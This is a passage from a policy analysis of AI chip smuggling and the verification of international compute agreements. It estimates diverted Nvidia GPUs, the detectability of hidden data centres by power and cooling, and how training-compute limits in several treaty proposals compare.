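In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch cites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Nvidia could find the gap only because it had the shipment records and visited the sites, and an inspector would need both.

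Trade statistics offer a broader check for diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of value to computing capacity Epoch uses for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not reflect diversion, because customs offices classify goods differently.

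Epoch's figure of 1.12 million for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips, which are probably counted under "everyone else" in the table of owners. They would make up a fifth of that group at Epoch's central estimate and nearly half at its upper limit. Counting them as Chinese would raise China's share of the 2025 stock from 5.5 to about 9 percent.

Enforcement is uneven. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Taiwan's planned controls would make unauthorized shipments to China a crime under its Foreign Trade Act, according to Asianet Newsable. The controls would help against exporters in Taiwan, but the Megaspeed chips were in Malaysia when they went missing.

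In all these cases, a correct count at the factory would not have revealed the problem, because TSMC made the chips for Nvidia and the first recorded buyers were real companies. A production list with serial numbers would show which chips were missing and who last owned them, but not where they were. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade.

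### Whether hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding existing chips already outside it. They argue that as AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to fail. Two of the eight proposals, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, include no measures for finding hidden chips.

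A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Data centres that draw less than about 5 megawatts don't need this special equipment.

How much this matters depends on the training limit an agreement sets. The last column below shows how much computation a cluster of each size could do in about ten months if each chip ran at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed.

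| H100s | Power | What is visible outside | Operations in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 10²⁷ |

The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit someone could break with a single container of H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁵, which 1,000 H100s could reach. Aguirre's proposal and one by Miotti and colleagues allow up to 10²⁷, and exceeding that would take something like 100,000 H100s, which are hard to conceal. The argument is therefore strong against the strict proposals but much weaker against the permissive ones.

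The 10,000-chip boundary is uncertain. It comes from one researcher's software for recognizing data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. But the detection limit depends on a site's power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. At Epoch's estimates of power per GPU, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would run about 6,800 H100s, or 4,800 Blackwells, which have the capacity of 12,000 H100s. The same inconspicuous building can therefore hold nearly twice as much computing capacity after one chip generation.

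Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a known corporate owner, leaving about a million untraced. That is a reasonable upper bound for a private smuggler at the end of 2025, but it is too low for a government, which could hide chips belonging to well-known companies under its authority. Those chips are counted as traced, although nobody abroad knows where most of them are. The paper doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other, which is its most important omission for an agreement between them.

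The claim that production control would hold up better is harder to test. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory into a monitored data centre, so they need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Smuggling under today's export controls suggests that some new chips would keep escaping. Epoch's estimates imply that about 3 percent of the computing capacity sold in 2024 reached China illegally, and nearly 4 percent in 2025. An agreement should lose less, since export controls have no chain of custody after the sale. But if factories produced 33 million H100-equivalents a year and only 1 percent escaped, that would still be enough to fill 33 hidden sites of 10,000 every year, and inspectors would have to keep searching.

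Even so, finding hidden clusters is harder than controlling production. Inspectors who control production know how many chips they are looking for, and they can tighten the rules at a few dozen factories and packaging plants. Those looking for hidden clusters have to sort through what Koopmanschap and Barten estimate to be between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above one megawatt, plus all the other buildings with similar power use. An owner can also generate electricity on site to keep it off the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that the search would fail first, but probably wrong that it could stop after the first round.

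Hidden chips wear out, and their owner could not easily replace them if production control worked. A cluster hidden at the start of 2027 would probably have lost most of its chips by 2033. In the meantime, better algorithms would more than make up for the loss. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the estimate cited in the MIRI draft, after three years 1,000 hidden H100s could do training that would have taken 27,000 at the start. Most of the hidden chips would still be running at that point.
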